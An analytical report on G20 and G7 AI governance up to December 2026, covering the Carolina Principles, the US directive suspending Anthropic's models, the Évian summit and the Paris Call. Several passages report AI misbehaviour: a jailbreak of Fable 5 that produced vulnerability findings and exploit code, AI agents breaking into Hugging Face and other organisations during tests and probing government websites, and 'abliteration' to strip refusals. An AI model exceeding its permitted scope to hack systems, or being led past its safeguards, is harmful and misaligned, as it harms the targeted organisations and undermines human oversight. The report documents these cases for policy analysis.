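| Five principles, mainly for those who build or run AI | Kept almost word for word; the G20 "supports" them |
| Five recommendations to governments, on research, infrastructure, regulation, jobs and cooperation | Kept almost word for word; the G20 only "takes note" of them |
| Request that governments carry out those recommendations | Dropped |
| Preamble, which mentions AI's implications for democracy and human rights | Dropped |
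| Definitions of an AI system and other terms | Dropped |
| Instructions to an OECD committee to write guidance, monitor governments and report within five years | Dropped |

In diplomatic language, "taking note" of a text means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The G20 governments therefore supported the principles that apply mostly to companies but not the advice addressed to themselves. The OECD's text isn't legally binding either, but the OECD expects governments to do their utmost to follow it and has a committee to check whether they do, while the G20 assigned no one to check.

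Under the safety principle, AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", even when someone misuses them. That would cover frontier models, but the G20 did not define unreasonable risk or treat the most capable models differently from others.

Governments were slow to act on the safety principle. The OECD's *Examples of AI* (2020), a review of national policies prepared for the G20, found that few focused mainly on safety, security or accountability. The T20 (2020), a network of think tanks that advises the G20, complained in a policy brief of little progress on governance.

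At their Rome summit in 2021, the leaders promised to "advance the implementation" of the principles while considering the needs of start-ups and small firms. The G20 Research Group's *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (2022) put members' compliance at 73 per cent. China, India, Britain and the United States got full marks, Canada and Germany got half, and South Africa got none. As with the G7's scores, high marks mean little because the promise was so vague.

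### India, Brazil and South Africa

G20 leaders issued their New Delhi declaration (G20, 2023) under India's presidency, less than two months before the Bletchley summit. It has a section on using AI "Responsibly for Good and for All". The leaders agreed to share AI's benefits fairly, reduce its risks and hold further discussions on international governance, according to Daily Excelsior's *G20 New Delhi Declaration*. They did not set up a body to hold those discussions. India's main digital project was a voluntary framework for digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as online identity and payments.

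Brazil made inequality the main theme of its 2024 presidency. At the Rio de Janeiro summit, the leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and raised concerns about workers' rights. Brazil had 22 working groups and several task forces, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, but it left AI mainly to the digital economy group.

South Africa gave AI more attention in 2025. It created a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development, which CAIDP's *G20 and Artificial Intelligence* lists among the year's work. In their Johannesburg declaration that November, G20 leaders supported an initiative to expand computing power and AI skills in Africa.

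The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit. President Trump accused South Africa of persecuting its white Afrikaner minority, which the South African government denies. The other leaders issued a declaration over American objections. The summit therefore endorsed the G20's most ambitious work on AI without the country where most frontier models are built.

None of the three declarations set out separate measures for frontier models. India, Brazil and South Africa were more concerned that poorer countries would be left without the computers, data and skills to use AI. This was a reasonable priority for them, but it did not help governments test dangerous models or warn each other about them.

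### The American presidency of 2026

The United States took over the presidency in December 2025. Its four working groups cover growth and deregulation, energy, trade, and innovation. The innovation group handles AI, other new technologies and worker training. This structure does not include South Africa's task force.

The US government excluded South Africa from the summit and every other G20 meeting of the year. Rubio accused the South African government of obstructing negotiations, leaking confidential information and ignoring American objections, according to Martí Noticias, a US government-funded news service.

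G20 innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Before the meeting, a White House official said that the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, 2026). Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended in person. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) noted that the American position largely matched what the biggest AI companies wanted.

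The main result was the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is about new technologies in general and never mentions AI by name. The ministers said governments should:

- apply existing rules for each sector, such as health or transport, where appropriate
- limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot deal with
- let companies try out new products under supervision, with exemptions from some rules
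- consider what people lose when regulation delays a useful technology

Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that the principles call on countries to avoid creating new AI regulators. The published text does not go that far, since a government that found a gap in its laws could create a regulator to fill it without departing from the principles. Other members may have softened what the White House wanted.

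Another passage is a greater obstacle to a permanent international body. The ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" and to develop their own policies. They supported only voluntary international cooperation.

In a longer statement (G20, 2026), the ministers discussed AI in public services, training, copyright, technical standards and supply chains. They expected consumers to decide, through free competition, which AI models best met their needs. On testing, they encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI", but did not mention dangerous capabilities or reporting incidents. They said they "acknowledge" the 2019 principles, whereas the ministers in Tsukuba had promised to be guided by them. A companion text, the AI Prosperity Compact, is about hiring and training workers.

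US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that every G20 country had endorsed the Carolina Principles, but South Africa was not invited, and the ministers spoke only for those "who assembled in Chapel Hill". China and Russia did support the principles. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) attributed this to tactics, arguing that Washington and Beijing both benefit from keeping outside limits on their developers low. The text was also easy to accept because it is not binding and leaves each government to make its own policy.

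Some officials involved were more worried about the risks than the text suggests. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told Bloomberg after the meeting that governments needed to prepare together for threats such as the recent attacks by rogue AI models. The same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009, told finance ministers that AI-driven cyberattacks were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

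### The Miami summit

G20 leaders are due to adopt the Carolina Principles on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf resort near Miami. The American government expects delegations from 34 countries but did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Cotidianul (2026), a Romanian newspaper that cited Reuters. The IMF's managing director had attended every G20 leaders' summit since she took office in 2019. Leaving out organisations that advise the G20 every year makes continuity harder.

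The leaders may not agree on a joint declaration. NDTV Profit expected the exclusion of South Africa, the war in Ukraine and trade disputes between the United States and China to complicate the negotiations. It also expected India to press for poorer countries to have access to computing power and the underlying AI models.

Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cited sources who thought the United States had removed much of the substance from the agenda and wanted the summit mainly as a setting for talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. If the two discuss dangerous AI models there, they will probably do so in private. Their governments have already agreed on a separate channel for AI incidents.

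### Britain's plan for 2027

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in Miami, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants frontier AI to be a main subject. In September 2026 he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Libnanews (2026) reported that on 9 November his government said it would put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions.

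Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants the leaders to agree to a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes four safeguards:

- People should stay in control of AI systems and be able to step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
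- Independent experts should assess how well companies manage the risks.
- AI should benefit the public, for example through science and medicine.

He based his warning on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it. It also found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems. The institute was due to publish proposed international technical standards before the Miami summit.

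If members agreed to the first three safeguards, the compact would be the G20's first substantial text on frontier risks. But Burnham has not explained who would assess the companies, what would count as an incident or what would happen to a company that hid one. He also admitted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*.

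Burnham would need American and Chinese support, and the Trump administration has used its own G20 presidency to argue against international oversight. A Politico report, relayed by the Greek news site Enikos in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, quoted a senior figure familiar with the British discussions who wanted something close to a "coalition of the willing". The report predicted that Burnham would avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead. A coalition could go ahead without reluctant members, but it would lose the main advantage of using the G20.

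### Is the G20 the right place?

The G20's advantage is its membership, which includes the home countries of the leading American and Chinese developers and of most of their customers. The members produce about 85 per cent of the world's economic output, according to CAIDP. A safety rule that only the G7 adopted would do nothing about a dangerous Chinese model, whereas a G20 rule would at least have China's consent. The group also acted quickly during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, an example Burnham hopes to follow.

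Even a vague agreement can have some effect because, as Stan pointed out, governments cite G20 language when they make rules at home. An official in India or Brazil who wanted to require safety tests could point to the 2019 principles, and a company that opposed the tests could now point to the Carolina Principles.

After seven years, the G20 has no shared test for AI models, no system for reporting incidents and no staff working on either. Later declarations mention the 2019 principles but mostly don't build on them. South Africa's task force lasted only a year. Each host has tied AI to its own priorities, from inequality in Brazil to deregulation in the United States, and Britain now wants to change direction again.

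Wide membership is also a disadvantage for some kinds of cooperation. The G20 cannot coordinate export controls on advanced chips because China is a member, and one of the controls' main purposes is to keep those chips from China. Lutnick said at Chapel Hill that he saw no reason to ease the controls. For the same reason, the G20 is a poor place to decide who gets access to restricted models. A government that found an unfixed flaw in the software that runs power stations would be reckless to tell all 21 members, including Russia.

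The G20 could more realistically agree on a few basic rules that don't require anyone to reveal secrets. Members could promise, for example, that their developers will report serious incidents to their own government, let independent experts test their models and keep a way to shut a system down. Members could also share general lessons from accidents after fixing the cause. This is close to what Burnham has proposed. National authorities could enforce the rules, which might make it easier for Washington to accept them.

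Even then, someone would have to check whether governments kept their promises. The Manchester summit comes at the end of the British presidency, so Britain would have almost no time to do this before another country took over. Britain could ask the OECD to monitor the compact, as the G7 did with the Hiroshima code, but China, India and Russia are not OECD members and might not want it to judge them.

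## The G7 from Apulia to Évian, 2024 to June 2026

Each G7 presidency from 2024 to 2026 had its own plans for AI alongside the Hiroshima process. Italy took up jobs and development, and Canada wanted more businesses and public services to use AI. France gave safety more attention again, but three days before its summit at Évian-les-Bains, the United States barred foreigners from using two of the world's most capable models. The leaders then had to discuss whether America's allies could count on access to American AI.

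### Jobs in Apulia, adoption at Kananaskis

Pope Francis joined the leaders' session on AI at the Apulia summit in June 2024, the first time a pope had addressed the G7. He urged the leaders to ban autonomous weapons and said no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The leaders made more modest plans, asking their labour ministers for an action plan on AI at work, which the ministers adopted in Cagliari that September. Italy also announced a centre with the UN Development Programme to help African countries get the computing power, data and skills to use AI. Italy relied mainly on the Hiroshima code and the new reporting system to address the risks of frontier models.

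A year later, at Kananaskis in Canada, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity". According to the text published by Canada's Prime Minister, they wanted to "drive innovation and adoption of secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI". They wanted public services to use AI to become more efficient, and small and medium-sized firms to get help adopting it. They still mentioned security and trust, but mainly as qualities of the AI they wanted people to use.

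The G7's industry and digital ministers met in Montréal in December 2025 to finish the year's work under Canada's presidency. The UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) lists four subjects: AI for growth, quantum technologies, a competitive digital economy and secure supply chains. The ministers agreed on a blueprint of practical steps for small firms to use AI. South Korea attended as a guest, and the OECD provided expertise (G7, 2025).

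Kananaskis took place four months after the Paris summit, where Vance had said he preferred to talk about opportunity. The new American government and its allies could agree on adoption, and they made many promises about it. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, calculated that digital subjects made up 47 per cent of all the leaders' commitments at Kananaskis, a share that had risen at every summit since 2009. The share fell at Évian, partly because wars and economic problems took up more of the leaders' texts.

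### How well members keep their AI promises

Bitter belongs to the G7 Research Group, the Toronto team whose compliance scores Kirton cited on 16 June 2026. The United States scored 76 per cent on the AI and quantum commitments of 2018 and 2025, in the middle of the G7. It scored 84 per cent on the wider digital commitments of 2025, below the average of 91 per cent.

The group selects some of the commitments from each summit and looks for evidence of what each member has done about them. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group averages the scores and converts the result into a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0 per cent, 0 becomes 50 per cent and +1 becomes 100 per cent. A government that started work on every commitment and finished none would get 50 per cent. A score of 91 per cent means an average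 of 0.82.

These scores need to be read with care, and not only because many of the promises are vague. A government gets credit for a programme that fits the wording even if it would have run the programme anyway. The scores also depend on which commitments the researchers choose, and those about adoption are easy to satisfy because most rich countries already subsidise AI in some way. None of Kirton's figures covers Évian.

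A good score is also weak evidence of how a government will treat its allies on matters the G7 has made no promises about. Four days before Kirton published the American figures, the US government had stopped every other G7 member from using Anthropic's newest models.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

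Other governments had some contact with these models before the order. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, and in early June Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the US Commerce Department. The directive required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, as it announced that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality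 in real time, according to its later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The directive was a letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick to one company about two models. Kirton mistakenly described it as an executive order by President Trump that covered America's latest and best AI. Trump had signed an executive order on AI ten days earlier, but that order asked developers to submit their models voluntarily for testing before release. The letter still had a very large effect, because it cut off American users as well as foreign ones.

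The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that the method was narrow and that the standard used to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users would, if applied to every developer, stop nearly all new releases.

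In its later post, Anthropic reported that every model it had tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, barring the British and the Japanese from Fable did nothing to keep this ability from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the US government did not publish its evidence. But Anthropic also said that CAISI, the American testing centre, had examined both the old safeguards and their replacements and considered them extremely strong.

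The directive's legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its power to set interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and on its power to require licences when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick used these powers to restrict people from every country.

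He also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the supplier did not hand over the technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive cancelled.

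The legal argument mattered to the other G7 governments because, if the department's reading is right, it can send a similar letter about any American AI service that foreigners use, without warning or consulting allies. Chatham House noted that such restrictions also shut out foreign safety institutes and cyber defenders, which weakens the evidence countries would need in a shared crisis.

### The trusted partners talks and the lunch at Évian

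The leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still switched off. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved foreign partners could use advanced American models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. The partners could be countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

This choice affects how much control allies would have. If France were a trusted partner, the French government could presumably decide which of its hospitals, banks and agencies got the model first. If the partners were companies, the US government and the developer would choose them one at a time, and an allied government might have no say in whether its own power grid was protected. The leaders also had to settle who would approve partners, what security rules partners must follow and whether the United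 States could remove them without notice. No public account of the talks answers these questions.

French president Emmanuel Macron said it was in Washington's own interest to make Mythos more widely available, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment. He expected progress "in coming weeks", according to a Reuters report in Japan Today.

On 17 June the leaders had a working lunch with about a dozen technology executives. *Évian 2026* (2026), a paper by the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, gives the lunch's official title as "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption". The guests included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the heads or senior executives of Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Synthesia (Britain), Domyn (Italy), Sakana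 AI (Japan) and Sarvam AI (India). Bitter saw the guest list as a sign that the other G7 members did not want to depend on the United States.

The lunch was private, and much of what outsiders know about Amodei's and Hassabis's proposals comes from unnamed people who spoke to CNBC, as relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Both men wanted a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI.

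Amodei was the more specific of the two. He suggested that the countries cooperate on structured access to frontier models, in which approved users get access on agreed conditions. He wanted trade in chips and other critical components to exclude China. He also thought governments should work together on the risks of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. His plan included three of the four tasks of cooperation on frontier AI: access, export controls and, to some extent, sharing information about threats.

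Altman called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyze impartially what models can do and give countries a place to cooperate, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. He also told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

The Policy Center for the New South presents Altman's idea as more open and global than the other two. But Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* reports that Altman's colleague Chris Lehane afterwards described it to reporters as a space for "the different democratic countries", with the United States in charge. By that description, Altman's forum would also exclude China, at least at first. The main difference is that Amodei's coalition would also control who could buy chips, which would make it harder to admit China later.

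Lehane added that common standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". A country that met the standards would have a stronger claim to the newest models, and American companies would have a safer export market. All three developers would benefit from this, since an order like the one of 12 June loses them customers. Their self-interest does not make their proposals wrong, but the governments would need to ask who would represent the users and countries that failed to qualify.

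Canadian prime minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to two of CNBC's sources. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said at the lunch that it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said. She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, although Europe had lost its access to Mythos five days earlier.

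Carney, Macron and von der Leyen seem to have accepted that the United States would lead, but they differed on what they wanted in return. Macron and von der Leyen asked for access, and neither publicly proposed a body that could overrule Washington. Trump called the meeting "excellent", said AI was "both great and could be bad", and stressed that the United States was ahead of China. The leaders and executives made no binding commitments and created no new institution.

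### What the leaders put in writing

The G7 leaders gave their main instructions on frontier AI in one paragraph of their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), a document mostly about trade, energy and economic imbalances. They cited rapid advances in frontier models as the reason for giving one task to their finance ministers and central bank governors and another to the G7 cyber expert group.

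The leaders asked the ministers and governors "to further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI, in finance and elsewhere, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. The discussions were to include financial supervisors and "representatives of global financial institutions and tech companies". The Reuters reports described the task as "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability, but the leaders asked only for discussion and did not request a report or set a date.

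The cyber expert group was, "as appropriate", to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices". Its members are specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors, who can warn one another about an attack on a bank but have no authority to test a model or to ask a developer what its AI agents have done. The leaders also encouraged "further dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions in existing G7 groups", but did not create a new group.

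Bitter also wrote that the leaders had unanimously agreed to share data and to use impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, which would have been a more important agreement. The growth statement contains no such agreement. His wording comes from the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), and he left out the end of the sentence, which gives the purpose as "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety".

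The verb is also weaker than Bitter's summary suggests. The leaders observed that science and policy "benefits from" sharing data, impartial evaluations and common standards. They promised to work with others to support research and evaluation on children's safety. That promise would cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm herself, but not a model that could break into a bank.

Still, unlike the paragraph on frontier AI, the text on minors includes specific safeguards and a deadline. The leaders called for parental controls and safety settings that are on by default when children use chatbots, among other measures, and asked their ministers to meet regularly and assess progress by the end of 2026. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea also supported the text. Leaders can be more precise about child protection because it is popular in every member country and does not require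 any government to reveal a secret or give up an advantage.

### How the United States eased the controls

Published accounts differ on when the restrictions ended, mainly because the government relaxed them in two steps and Anthropic needed time to turn the models back on. The company's statements and Lutnick's letters give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
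| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires licences for foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 17 June | G7 leaders have lunch with the AI executives at Évian |
| 26 June | The department allows Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners"; Anthropic restores it to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available worldwide again |

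Mayer Brown said the second letter came one week after the first, but the dates it gave are two weeks apart. Chatham House said the shutdown came a day after the directive, but Anthropic announced it on the evening of the directive.

The phrase "trusted partners" has caused some confusion because it was used both by the leaders at Évian and in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which Fortune (2026) quoted from a Bloomberg report. The partners in Lutnick's letter were all American, so allied governments got nothing from this first step. The letter also exempted foreigners who worked for those partners, so a French engineer at an American power company on the list could use Mythos 5 even though a French power company could not.

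Lutnick lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to several measures, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised American agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

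These promises brought Anthropic closer to Washington, but the company did not offer the same terms to the other G7 governments. Britain or Japan would still have to rely on separate arrangements with Anthropic or on what American officials chose to tell them.

One part of the settlement, a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, could help other countries more directly. Anthropic began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. It might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about whether the Amazon method was serious. Allied governments could use the scale to explain their decisions to one another, but they would need their own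 testers to check the scores, because developers will often prefer low ones.

### What came of Évian by December

After 1 July, allies sought access to Mythos mainly through Anthropic. The company resumed work with the American government on its plan to extend Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. A European Commission spokesman said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

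The trusted partners scheme seems to have gone no further as a G7 project. Glasswing serves some of the same purpose, because a foreign organisation can apply to use a restricted model for defence. But a company runs it, the American government can interrupt it, and the other G7 members have no agreed right to join, to be consulted or to appeal. The progress Macron expected came within weeks, but through an American decision that Washington could reverse.

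The finance ministers did more than the leaders had asked. At a meeting in Bangkok in October, they approved a series of tabletop exercises in which officials talk through simulated cyberattacks that use frontier AI. Japanese finance minister Satsuki Katayama announced the plan, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. An official from her ministry said that the exercises would test existing procedures and that governments would revise their crisis manuals afterwards. Private banks might join some of the exercises. The Italian news agency Radiocor reported that the French presidency's communiqué referred more vaguely to ways to strengthen "collective" preparedness.

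If the exercises take place, they may be the most practical result of Évian. In an exercise where an AI agent breaks into a payment system used in several countries, officials could discover that two central banks each expected the other to warn the banks, or that nobody had the developer's emergency number. Finance officials were well placed to move quickly because they already had a cyber group, regular meetings and a shared interest in preventing a banking crisis. But their exercises would not determine, before a new model's release, whether it was dangerous.

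Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had talked to his G7 counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 20 October, the G7's digital ministers met online with the OECD to discuss the security of frontier models. France issued a chair's statement, which gives the host's account of a meeting and commits members to less than a declaration they have all negotiated.

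The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) summarised the Japanese government's provisional translation of the statement in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The statement is much closer to the concerns of Bletchley Park than anything agreed at Kananaskis. The ministers discussed cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. They considered what developers should do at every stage, including before release. They also saw a need for members to coordinate how they share information about risks and incidents.

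The difficulty is that several G7 groups already deal with parts of this subject. France listed four:

- the digital and technology working group
- the cybersecurity working group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies
- the cyber expert group, which belongs to the finance track
- the Ise-Shima cyber group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track

In a serious incident, the cybersecurity agencies might understand the software flaw, the finance group the danger to banks, and the foreign ministries the possible involvement of another state. No one has the job of combining what they know. The ministers therefore considered a dedicated high-level group to link the tracks, especially when a serious problem develops quickly. France recorded the group as one of several options, and the members did not decide to create it.

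Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that the ministers had also agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. Such methods would extend to frontier models the kind of standards that the leaders at Évian had mentioned only for children's safety. But agreeing to consider them is a weak commitment, and the ministers planned to build on existing work, including the network of testing institutes and the Hiroshima reports, whose limits they would inherit.

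The governments continued their work on minors at the same meeting, with the five partner countries present for that item. France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online, and the governments planned further talks on starting it. After the October meeting, France had only two months left in its presidency to work on frontier AI. The United States takes over in January 2027, so the government that issued the June directive will decide whether the high-level group stays on the G7's agenda.

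## Separate coalitions after Évian, July to December 2026

While the G7 considered whether to create a high-level group on frontier AI, its members were making arrangements outside it. On 9 November 2026, France won support from governments and AI companies for a declaration on the safety of frontier models. Six days later, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains. Meanwhile, the United States and China were trying to agree on how to warn each other about AI accidents.

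Several such accidents had made the subject more urgent. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after revealing that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit linked politicians' and executives' growing concern to hacking by rogue agents.

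### The Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron held the November meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The roughly 50 participants, many joining by video, included heads of government, AI executives, researchers, and UN and OECD officials. The meeting followed up the leaders' lunch with executives at Évian, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). It produced a declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

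The United States did not sign the Call and could have held up a similar text in the G7. Macron avoided that risk by inviting companies and a mixed group of countries instead. But as a result, no existing forum is responsible for revisiting the Call.

The signatories agreed to create a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, focused on cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. They would publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, which might also hold testing tools and the results of stress tests. This could correct the main fault of the Hiroshima reports, which is that they are hard to compare. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, it would also help the public see past the "cryptic warnings"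 companies give about their own models.

Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise on independent testing is weaker. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". This wording allows a company that already gives a government institute access to its models to carry on as before, and one that refuses to say that access would not be appropriate.

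The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This could matter in a country with demanding standards, but companies have nothing to comply with where the government has not set or recognised any. The Call sets no deadline for governments to write them.

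Developers promised to have mechanisms for shutting down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover agents that escape during a company's own tests. But the Call does not specify when a company must use these mechanisms. At Seoul in 2024, companies had at least promised to stop if they could not bring a severe risk below a threshold, though each chose its own threshold. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the new declaration has no shared risk limits.

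The words "within their control" also leave out copies of open models, because a developer cannot switch off a model that someone else has downloaded. The developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They said it was important to address this danger without losing the benefits of open models, but did not promise any specific measure.

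The Call is most tentative on early warning. It describes rapid alert systems as "essential", but the signatories only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing information about serious ones. They would also explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Warnings could pass between companies, between governments, or from a company to a government. The Call sets no time limit and does not specify which government a company should tell first. If an American company's agent attacked a Norwegian bank, the company could tell the US government without telling Norway's.

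Governments made a firmer promise to give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Each government can do this under its own law, without waiting for the others. Governments also recognised a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

The French presidency said the Call was the first declaration to bring together company commitments to an international response, ABC Color reported. That seems inconsistent with the companies' Seoul commitments, which were in some ways more specific. The Call's main additions are the promises on shutdown and whistleblowers. The Call also differs greatly from the statement France issued at its AI summit in February 2025, which did not mention loss of control.

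CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in it, but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews noted that the French announcement gave neither a timetable nor penalties. The French and Dutch copies list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy omits the word. No version gives anyone the job of checking whether the signatories keep their promises.

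### Who attended and who signed

The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom joined Macron at the meeting, as did US treasury secretary Scott Bessent. The European Union sent no official representative, according to *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

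These three may have signed late, since the Canadian government said the declaration was still open and the list was being updated. But the nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly those whose leaders attended, so the Dutch foreign ministry may have confused participants with signatories. Global News also counted Japan as an endorser, so Japan is somewhat more likely to have signed than the other two. On the evening of 10 November, Stanciuc still put the number of signatories at six.

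The number of companies also varies between sources, partly because some reports counted those that attended the meeting, which the French presidency put at seven. The Canadian list has ten corporate signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list has all of these except Sakana AI. Canada also names four research and civil-society organisations, including LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio leads.

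The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, and Amazon and xAI are missing from both lists. Germany and Italy did not sign either, although a company from each country did. At most four G7 governments therefore support the Call, and perhaps only two.

The American absence matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are subject to American law. They can promise to support outside testing, but the US government could stop them from giving a foreign tester access, as it did to Anthropic in June. Washington has also made no promise under the Call to pass on a warning from one of these companies.

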